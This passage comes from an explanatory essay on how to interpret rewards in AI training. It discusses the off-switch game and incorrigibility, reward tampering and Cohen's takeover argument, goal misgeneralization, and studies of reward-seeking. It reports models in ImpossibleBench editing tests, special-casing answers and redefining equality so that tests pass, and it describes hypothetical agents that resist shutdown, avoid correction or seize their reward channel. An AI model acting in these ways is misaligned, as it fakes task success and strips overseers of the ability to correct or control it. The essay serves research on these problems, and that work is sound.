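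A model that predicts people's behaviour better may not help a robot infer their objectives either. In one small example, Milli and Dragan compare two models of a person on nine observations. The first gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second does. But when a robot uses the first model to infer the person's objectives, it gives the correct set of answers a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 when it uses the second.

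Alice's robot faces the same danger because it assumes that she chose her reward to work well on her training maps. If she copied the reward from another project, the robot will draw firm conclusions from choices she never made. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

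One reply is to assume less about the designer by lowering β from 1 to 0.1. The robot whose training maps included lava then estimates a 36% chance of harm and goes around it. It gives up a harmless shortcut if Alice knew what she was doing, but avoids a loss of 9 if she didn't. Another reply is that a mistaken inference about a reward's purpose doesn't show that the reward had none.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

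A robot that is unsure of its purpose has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of Rob, an assistant considering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, she will approve with probability 0.6, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

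If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking shrinks from 8 to 0.5. It disappears once Rob is certain. Critics of this approach argue that a capable agent could collect all the available evidence about what people want and would then learn nothing new from their objections. An agent that foresaw this might resist being switched off now so that it could later act on what it had learned.

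People need an off switch most when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The usual reply, that an agent whose final beliefs are correct will do what people want and so nobody loses anything when it stops deferring, is true but doesn't cover those cases. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with the error, an action worth −50 to people looks valuable to the system, and it ignores their instruction to shut down. These cases reduce the average outcome by 2.5, while the most people can gain in any case is 2. If the designers hard-code the system to obey the instruction, people can get an average of 0.9, but only if the system can't avoid the situations in which the instruction works. Carey suggests looking for shutdown methods that need only one small verified part of the system to be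 correct, instead of its whole model of what people value.

Small communication errors matter too. In the second hotel example, a 2% chance that Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or vice versa, makes asking worth 39.7, which is less than booking at once. Neth adds that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, so a robot that avoids lava by planning for the worst case may have the same problem. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving the person more information can even make an agent defer less. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

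*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a reply that suits the purpose view better. It argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will care whether it evades an order that expresses them. A shutdown request is a credible signal that carrying on risks a worse outcome, and because a catastrophe would be so bad, many such agents would try to shut down. If the designers want the agent to obey even when it disagrees, obedience is part of what the reward was meant to track, and learning more about the reward's purpose gives the agent more reason to obey. But the agent must have understood that part of the purpose correctly, and an error like Carey's could affect it as easily as any other part.

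## Where the four views predict different behaviour and different failures

Suppose the coding agent was trained with a test file it couldn't edit and now does well on its tasks. Its developers then make one of four changes. They let the agent edit the test file, move the agent to projects without tests, change the reward numbers but not their ranking, or keep the rewards and rewrite the agent's instructions or background documents. Training continues except on the projects without tests, which provide no reward.

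The table shows what each view predicts. An asterisk marks a prediction that needs an added assumption about what the trained model has learned.

| Change | View | What to expect | What counts as a failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable test file | Measurement | The agent edits the file if that is the easiest way to pass* | A score that the specified tests would not give | A better measure: score with a protected copy of the tests |
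| | Training-role | Editing spreads once the agent tries it and earns a reward | A habit of editing tests | A different schedule: no reward for attempts that touch the file |
| | Preference-role | The agent edits, because editing now ranks highest* | A ranking with editing above honest work | A reward that ranks honest work first even when editing is possible |
| | Purpose | The agent leaves the tests alone* | A pass for incorrect code | An agent that is unsure of the purpose and asks |
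| No tests | Measurement | No prediction | None, because nothing measures success | A measure that works there, such as expert review |
| | Training-role | The agent keeps its old habits* | An unwanted habit | Training on more varied projects |
| | Preference-role | The agent does what the reward would rank highest there* | A ranking that goes wrong in the new projects | A reward that keeps its ranking after transfer |
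| | Purpose | The agent tries to write correct code* | Incorrect code | An agent that asks when the purpose is unclear |
| New numbers, same ranking | Measurement | No change | None | None |
| | Training-role | Learning may speed up, slow down or become unstable | Poor learning | A different schedule |
| | Preference-role | The same policies remain best | None | None |
| | Purpose | No change | None | None |
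| New text, same rewards | Measurement | The agent still tries to pass the suite* | None | None |
| | Training-role | The agent may learn different habits* | A bad habit that spreads to other instructions | Different instructions during training |
| | Preference-role | The same policies remain best | A ranking that ignores what the instructions forbid | A reward that depends on the instructions |
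| | Purpose | The agent follows the purpose that the text reveals* | A pass for code that doesn't do what the text asks | A clearer statement of the purpose |

### Why so many predictions need an assumption

The four views are about what a reward means, but a model can learn to pursue something else. Three agents could score equally in training even though one has learned to write correct code, another to make the test file report a pass, and the third to get a high number from whatever grades it. If the test file becomes editable, the agent that learned to write correct code leaves it alone, but the other two may edit it. On a project without tests, the agent that learned to get a pass might write a trivial test and pass it, while the agent that learned to get a high number has nothing to aim at until it works out who is grading.

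All three agents are possible under any of the four views. The measurement view predicts editing only if we also assume that a model comes to pursue what its reward measures.

That assumption can fail even for agents that plan. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to choose rewards for future AI systems, considers agents that judge a plan by a learned estimate of its reward instead of by the reward function. Its example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned estimate rates taking it as bad, even though it would be rewarding. Training corrects such an estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

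### An editable test file

Suppose a program fails 3 of 40 tests, and the agent deletes those 3. The suite now passes and the reward is 1. That reward is accurate if the measuring procedure is "run whatever is in the file", but it should have been 0 if the procedure is "run these 40 tests". On the measurement view, we can't tell whether anything has gone wrong until someone states the procedure exactly.

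Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied what models do when passing the tests conflicts with doing the task. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, where they had added a test that contradicted an existing one, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time.

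Models cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the passing attempts that the researchers classified. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also returned special answers for particular tests, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, and counted calls so that the same input could give different outputs. Making the tests read-only was therefore especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not prevent the other methods. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

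All four methods produce the same pass, so neither the measurement view nor the preference-role view explains why models chose different methods. The training-role view can attribute the difference to habits from training, but nobody could have predicted those habits from the view alone. The result still supports part of the training-role view's advice, because a repair that blocks one method works only for models that rely on that method.

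### Projects without tests

*Reward Function Design* distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization, in which what an agent has learned to value diverges from the reward in unfamiliar situations. A project without tests has no score to game, so if an agent writes code there that only looks finished, the failure must lie in what it learned earlier, and the measurement view has no term for this failure.

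On the preference-role view, the developers could try to extend the ranking by learning a reward from expert programmers. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong even when the new setting differs only in how likely each result is. In the earlier example, deploying a program succeeds half the time, and the true reward is 10 for success and −10 for failure, which averages 0. A reward of −100 for success and 100 for failure also averages 0, so the experts' behaviour can't distinguish the two. On new servers where 90% of deployments succeed, deploying is worth 8 under the true reward but −80 under the other.

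For any value we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and assigns that value to deploying on the new servers. The theorem holds for rewards that can depend on the result of an action, and for data that show only how much each action is worth on average. Asking people whether they prefer success or failure would rule out the absurd reward.

Success is easier to define under the purpose view, because the developers still want correct code. But the view's prediction that the agent will try to write correct code depends on the strongest assumption in the table, that training on test results taught the agent what the tests were for.

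### New numbers with the same ranking

Only the training-role view leads us to expect a change when rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure become 10 and 9. The switch doesn't affect GRPO's updates, but it does affect those of the plain policy gradient. Suppose an attempt passes with probability 0.5 and a single weight controls the odds. A pass pushes the weight by +0.5 times the reward, and a failure by −0.5 times the reward, so the switch changes the pushes from +0.5 and 0 to +5 and −4.5.

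| Rewards | Push after a pass | Push after a failure | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 9 | +5 | −4.5 | +0.25 | 4.75 |

The average push is the same, but the spread is 19 times as large, so the developers would need 361 times as many attempts to estimate the right direction equally well.

The choice of reward values can also help an agent learn. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) measures how informative a reward function is by how much the agent's current policy would improve if it received those rewards. The most informative reward can therefore change as the agent learns, even though the task stays the same. Experiments on two navigation tasks supported the method.

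A robot that uses the rule in *Inverse Reward Design* to infer its designer's purpose would treat both sets of numbers alike, because the rule depends only on the behaviour that a reward produces in training. All this assumes that the new numbers preserve the ranking of both outcomes and gambles. Changing only the −50 for a crash in Knox's driving example would change how much risk is worth taking.

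### New instructions with the same rewards

On the measurement view, any code that passes the tests counts as a pass, whatever the developers asked for. On the purpose view, a hard-coded pass is false if the developers asked for working code, but may be true if they asked only for passing tests.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast two similar hypotheses about how people teach with reward and punishment. The feedback might reinforce behaviour, or it might communicate a target to a learner who reasons about what the teacher wants. A learner who treats feedback as communication should use any instructions to interpret it.

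The training-role view also allows instructions to matter, but for a different reason. In the policy gradient, the reward multiplies ∇ log π_θ(y | x), and x includes the instructions. The same reward for the same response can therefore change the weights differently under different instructions. We can't tell from the formula whether a habit learned under one instruction will spread to others. Developers who use an inoculation prompt, which permits an unwanted behaviour during training, hope the behaviour will spread less to other instructions.

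Instructions affect what a trained model does. When Zhong and colleagues gave models short, self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the models to write a correct function and pass every test, which was impossible, so some of this cheating obeyed half of a contradictory request. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that never mentioned passing the tests.

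On the tasks from real software projects, letting agents flag a problem for a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This is close to the repair the purpose view recommends, but the drop in cheating doesn't show that the agents were uncertain about the tests' purpose, because the researchers had told them to flag errors.

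### Do the views answer different questions?

Perhaps the four views are compatible, because each addresses a different question. The measurement view could explain what the number records, for the engineer who runs the test server. The training-role view could describe what the algorithm does with the number. The purpose view could help the designer judge whether the number is right, and the preference-role view could describe what the trained model chooses.

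Theorists already separate some of these questions. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They ask separately what Alice's task is and which signal would convey it to Bob, and suggest that reward answers only the second question. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it.

An experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how far the answers can differ. A simulated bird searches three corridors for worms, and its designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird can see a worm only when they share a square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked.

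| Bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Gets a reward only for eating | 0.09 |
| Gets a reward for eating and for actions it hasn't tried recently | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

Sorg and colleagues found that the designer's own goal worked very badly as a reward for their limited agents. The best reward they found gave the recency of actions almost seven times the weight of eating. They conjecture that this reward's advantage disappears for agents without such limits, which could pursue the designer's goal directly.

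Separating these questions settles some disputes. The reward of 1 for a hard-coded program is accurate as a record of the tests but false as a report about the code, and the engineer and the designer can agree on both points. Switching the rewards to 10 and 9 doesn't change the best policy but makes plain policy-gradient learning noisier, so the preference-role and training-role views are both right.

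The preference-role view matches the trained model least well. The ranking belongs to the reward function, and a model trained on that function may have learned a different ranking or none. If the reward's meaning depends on the trained model, we have to find out what the model learned, and we can't get that from any of the four views.

### Disagreements that remain

One remaining disagreement is about which link in a causal chain a signal refers to. Correct code produces the right outputs, which produce a pass in the test file, which produces a 1 on the server. In ordinary training these occur together. Saying that the designer or the engineer decides what the signal refers to doesn't settle which link it is, because a designer might have wanted correct outputs or satisfied users, and an engineer can count either the edited file or the original 40 tests. *Reward Function Design* describes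 a harder case, where a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. If reviewers catch and penalise 8 of an agent's 10 lies, "caught" fits all ten signals and "lied" fits only eight. The essay argues that the agent will learn to avoid getting caught, but the essay is mainly about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

People also disagree about whether models come to track the grader. Turner expects that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce models that pursue reward for its own sake. The writer gwern objects, in a response recorded in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A model could also track the grader only as a means to something else. To test for either kind of tracking, developers could tell an agent that the grader now checks only formatting,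 without changing the task. An agent that tracks the grader should then put less effort into correct code.

The last disagreement is about whether the way a task is framed during training changes what a model learns. Developers could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same responses with the same rewards, but telling one to write working code and the other to pass the tests by any means. They would then give both copies the same neutral instruction. If the copies behave differently, the rewards alone didn't determine what they learned. *ImpossibleBench* can't settle this because its prompts changed the models' behaviour without any further training.

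## Whether a reward refers to the world, the sensor or the signal itself

In the causal chain that leads to a reward, something happens in the world, a sensor registers it, a program turns the reading into a number, and the learning algorithm receives that number. For the coding agent, the sensor is a log of test results, and the program is a script that scores the log.

If every link works throughout training, past rewards can't show which link they depend on. "I get a 1 when my code is correct" and "I get a 1 when the log records a pass" fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. By Bayes' rule, an agent should multiply its odds between two hypotheses by

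P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis)

and this ratio is 1 when both hypotheses predicted every reward correctly. An agent that starts out thinking one of them nine times as likely as the other will still think so after a million rewards.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could reach the wrong conclusion about what its reward refers to and then take control of that reward. In the paper's example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box is always right, so the problem is not a badly chosen measure. Michael Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this problem because it suggests that a better specification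 would prevent it.

The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures, which is closer to the agent's own computation. In a 2022 article on The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe how the agent could test the two hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera.

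| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal hypothesis predicts | Proximal hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with a 1 on it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second row refutes the distal hypothesis, however plausible it was before. A similar test could refute the camera hypothesis and support the hypothesis that reward is the number in the wire behind the camera. But no test could support the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis, because the agent always receives whatever comes out of the end of the chain.

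One could object that the sheet of paper refutes only a claim about which number arrives, not the claim that the number is supposed to report what is on the box. An agent that understood its reward as a report would conclude that the paper was blocking the view, much as de Font-Reaulx expects a rational agent to discount manufactured reward as misleading evidence. Cohen and colleagues answer that if people send a large reward to show that something has satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that. An agent that discounts the paper must already favour the box for some other reason, such as a strong prior belief about what people want.

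### What the argument assumes

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions in order:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, can't do well without working out early in each game what earns points.
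2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal hypothesis vastly more likely than the proximal one.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would let it take over the world and so secure its reward.
6. It can beat less capable agents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

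A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.7, and a test takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can keep a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera after the test. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 10%, its expected reward for each step after the test is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Over 1,000 steps, the expected total is about 729 with testing and 700 with honest work alone, so the agent tests. Over five steps, the totals are about 2.9 and 3.5, so it doesn't. If the probability were one in a million, testing would have the higher expected total only if the agent had more than about 2.3 million steps ahead of it.

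Cohen accepts that some agents would never run the test. For a chess program, "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and could be made to report a false win. An agent that maximizes reward only over the next hour has little time to use what it learns. It might still break the clock that marks the end of the hour, so Cohen thinks designers should ask how long breaking it would take. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that avoids the test because it plans for the worst case, like the robot that avoided lava.

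Designers could also try to teach an agent the difference. The podcast's hosts suggest covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent would need a signal for "doesn't count", such as a button, and that a new proximal hypothesis would then fit all the data: the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the old one, and enough such exceptions might make it too complicated for the agent to give it much weight. Cohen wants researchers to investigate whether that could work.

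Under the last two assumptions, tampering becomes catastrophic. People would soon switch off an agent that only covered its camera, so an agent planning for high reward over the long term has to stop them. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays, until none was left for us. Cohen concedes that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might seek power too, but it would use it to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better. These two assumptions are much more speculative than the others, and an agent could adopt the proximal hypothesis even if both were false.

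### Apricots and ghosts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described a similar problem in Arbital's *Environmental goals*. Suppose we want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see one there. The AI could fool the person with a fake apricot, seize the button, change how the button connects to the AI's reward signal, or take over the signal itself. We want the AI to have an environmental goal, meaning a result in the world, but training depends on the signal.

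Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem, which he notes nobody had tested. A hidden variable E₁ is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. During early training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by keeping every number it outputs between 0 and 0.5. Under these restrictions, the agent can get a reward only by making E₁ equal 1. The designers then lift the restrictions, and the agent can get a reward more easily without an apricot. The challenge is to train an agent that uses its new abilities to produce apricots more effectively. Switching off its learning doesn't count as a solution, because the agent wouldn't get any better at producing them.

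Yudkowsky suggests two approaches. Designers could use statistical methods for finding hidden causes to pick out E₁ while the agent is still passive, then make E₁ the agent's goal. Or they could repeatedly give the agent new ways to fake its reward, mark each fake with an extra signal, and later turn that signal off to see whether the agent has learned not to fake. He thinks the second approach would be easier to try but might teach the agent to avoid only its own tampering. He has more hope that an agent aimed at the hidden cause would keep producing apricots if someone else interfered with the button. Cohen's reply about the cancel button also applies to the extra signal, since the agent could learn to get rewards that nobody marks as fake.

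In Yudkowsky's example, the apricot that the agent aims at exists. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* considers cases where the target might not. Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of strangers. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank any world with pictures of mass graves low, but they don't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out, so the AI may learn to prefer unreported massacres to reported ones.

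Basing an AI's objective on what actually happens, instead of what a person believes, doesn't work for everything people value. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, nothing that actually happens corresponds to it. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of it, and to say what "correspond" means. Trees are a promising case because we can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an AI with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem, because they can't foresee every effect, and some actions may not fit their model at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a premodern person's.

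"Correct code" is more like "tree" than "ghost" in that it refers to something real, at least if the developers have written down what the program should do. It is harder to say whether "helpful" does, because people disagree about what is helpful, and an AI can't resolve their disagreements by observing the world more accurately.

### Why the frog's case is easier

Cohen takes the terms "distal" and "proximal" from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content. When a frog sees a fly, the signal in its brain correlates with the fly, the light from the fly, and activity in the frog's retina. The puzzle is why the signal should mean "fly" and not "retinal activity". A small dark moving dot would be as far away as the fly, so the choice between "fly" and "small dark moving dot" isn't about distance. Yudkowsky's fake apricot is like the dot, while the hijacked signal is like the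 retinal activity.

A frog that catches only drifting seeds will starve, however active its retina is, so the historical theories of Millikan and Shea can support interpreting the frog's signal as "fly", or at least "food".

Cohen's agent gets the same reward whether the camera reads a 1 on the box or a 1 on a piece of paper. On the purpose view, the reward is about the box because the developers had a reason for pointing the camera there, but the agent can't tell this from its rewards.

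### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to separate two ways of interfering with a reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out a reason to tamper, but they can't prove that an agent has one, because a possible influence may turn out to have no effect.

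| What the agent does | Path to the reward |
|---|---|
| The task | Action → state of the world → reward |
| Tampers with the reward function | Action → reward function → reward |
| Tampers with its inputs | Action → relation between world and sensor → observation → reward |

Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want the reward to equal the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In one version, two switches on the floor set the reward for each diamond and each rock to +1 or −1. If the agent sets both to +1, collecting one diamond and two rocks earns it 3 instead of the intended −1. In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds in a camera image, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens.

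A coding agent that rewrites its scoring script to return 1 every time is tampering with its reward function. If it leaves the script unchanged but gives it a forged log, it is tampering with the function's inputs. Hard-coding the answers is neither kind of tampering, because the script and the log both still work as they should.

Everitt and colleagues point out that we can't identify tampering with the reward function from the rules of the environment alone. Someone has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions the designers expected it to work. Without that information, a switch on the floor is just another object that affects the reward. Even their formal definition of tampering therefore depends on the designers' intentions, which supports the purpose view.

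### Judging the future by the present reward function

One repair is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state of the world and Θ_t the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times, so it can gain by changing Θ_t. The repaired agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. It can't change Θ_k, because that function was already in place when it chose.

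Suppose the grid starts with the switches set wrongly, at +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent flips the diamond switch and gathers two rocks and a diamond, it will receive 3. But its present reward function values that outcome at only 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 2 for gathering the two rocks alone, so the agent has no reason to flip the switch. The same function also leads it to collect rocks, which is the mistake the designers need to correct.

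In the example, a user can correct the reward function by setting both switches properly when the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to avoid the user if it plans as though its current reward function will control all its future actions. Such an agent walks past the user, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage, so designers must decide whether protection or correction matters more.

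The repair also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, others can read the reward function, because the agent might then gain by changing it to look more cooperative. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in use.

Another repair is for the agent to learn the intended reward function from people, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent can't change what they intended, so under similar assumptions its only reason to influence their feedback is to make it more informative. That could include interrogating them by force. The agent's model of how people give feedback may also not fit feedback that the agent has corrupted.

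The agent could instead predict which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It then doesn't need that model of feedback, but it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

### Defining reward over the agent's model of the world

Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. An unchanged function that counts diamonds in a camera image will also count pictures of diamonds stuck on the lens. Inputs are harder to protect because an agent can run its reward function on any imagined image, but it can't as easily calculate which image a given state of the world would produce.

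In principle, a reward based on the agent's entire history could solve this by rewarding only one exact sequence of moves that completes the task. But designers who knew that sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical idea, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Its observations then matter only because they keep those beliefs accurate. Suppose the agent sticks four fake diamonds on its lens and looks at an empty goal area. A reward function based on the image counts four diamonds, but one based on the agent's beliefs counts none, provided the agent knows they are fake.

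This works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite outcome. The agent may therefore have a reason to preserve its old model, even if a new one would be more accurate. Planning as though the current model will stay in use can remove that reason, as it did for the reward function.

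The beliefs must also be about diamonds. A model trained to predict observations needs to track the real diamonds only if some later observation could reveal them. In the grid, one could, because the agent can clear its lens. If the pictures were permanent, the model could predict every image without representing what was behind them. Even when the model represents the diamonds, the designers still have to find the part of it that stands for diamonds and not for pictures of them. This is the pointers problem again, applied to the agent's model instead of a person's.

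Everitt and colleagues limit their claims to reward tampering. Their fixes don't specify what designers should reward. They apply to agents that optimise the objective in the diagram, but a trained network may have learned to pursue a different one.

### Does the argument apply to trained networks?

Cohen's argument is easiest to accept for an agent that explicitly predicts its rewards and plans to increase them. A network trained by policy gradient need not do either, and Turner's argument that reward only updates the network suggests that the network may never pursue reward. One of the podcast's hosts compares such training to dog breeding, where a breeder can pick the best of ten puppies to breed from without any of them knowing about the selection or wanting it.

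Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games still has to learn its goal in each one. It must treat something it observes, such as the on-screen score, as evidence about that goal, and it might then interfere with that observation. Similarly, an assistant that relies on hearing "perfect, that's great" could interfere with what its microphone picks up. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he also says that a system is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

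The hosts also raise Turner's example of evolution, which didn't make genetic fitness our main goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test people only in actual situations. For example, it hasn't had time to adapt them to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate situations an agent hasn't met yet and correct the agent's behaviour in advance.

Cohen's reply is convincing for agents that must discover their goals as they act, but it shifts the argument from the reward used in training to the score on the screen, which need not be the same. For a coding agent, the equivalent of that score would be the test results it reads between attempts. It might forge these even if it had no interest in the number sent to the learning algorithm. A coding agent also has written instructions, so it doesn't have to infer its whole goal from test results.

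The reply also doesn't show that training will produce a network that tests hypotheses about its goal. Cohen argues that very high performance requires such testing, at least on tasks where the goal isn't clear from the start. He accepts that training on a narrow task such as chess could produce a network that simply tries to win, which he would describe as having an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. His argument doesn't rule out that training on many different tasks could produce the same kind of bias towards correct code.

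## What trained models turn out to pursue

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun to test what an agent learns from a correctly specified reward. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

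The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding enemies.

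"Get the coin" and "move right" both earned 10 in every training level, so the rewards couldn't separate them. The network and the learning algorithm determined which one the agent learned, probably favouring whatever was easier to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its rewards had never favoured colour over shape. On both the measurement view and the purpose view, the CoinRun reward was about the coin, but that didn't predict what the agent would pursue.

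A trained agent may not pursue a single goal. The algorithm trained one part of the agent to choose actions and another, called the critic, to estimate future reward, and the two parts learned different substitutes for the coin. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times and kept going right, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

More varied training largely fixes this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, though this creates a surprisingly small difference in reward. An agent that always moves right, hits a randomly placed coin half the time and otherwise never fails would average 9.9 per level, against 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering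 coins over the last fifth of each training level taught an agent to find them anywhere.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Training on varied levels can correct an agent that has learned to move right, because moving right loses in some of them. An agent that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards is harder to correct, because it adapts to each new level and scores as well as an agent that pursues the goal its developers intended. To tell these two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

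To test, for example, whether a model prioritises the preferences of the grader or of users, the researchers generate about 4,600 articles, memos and papers in which OpenAI's grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and an equal number in which users favour ordinary loops. They train one copy of the model on all of these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, from prompts that mention neither preference.

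If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measurement is

gap = R(grader favours comprehensions, users favour loops) − R(grader favours loops, users favour comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points towards the grader. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. The documents describe only preferences, never an AI model acting on them, so imitation can't explain the result.

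The opposing preference is essential because in an earlier version, where each model learned about only one authority, the researchers could not tell whom the model was trying to please. For example, one model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would support compliance with the law, and used comprehensions.

To check the final version of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and the training had moved it towards users, but not far enough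 to reverse the lean. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the sign of a gap can reflect how the model leaned before the training under study, so changes in the gap are more informative.

### Broken promises and edited tests

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap towards the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so training had not just made the model more responsive to everything it read.

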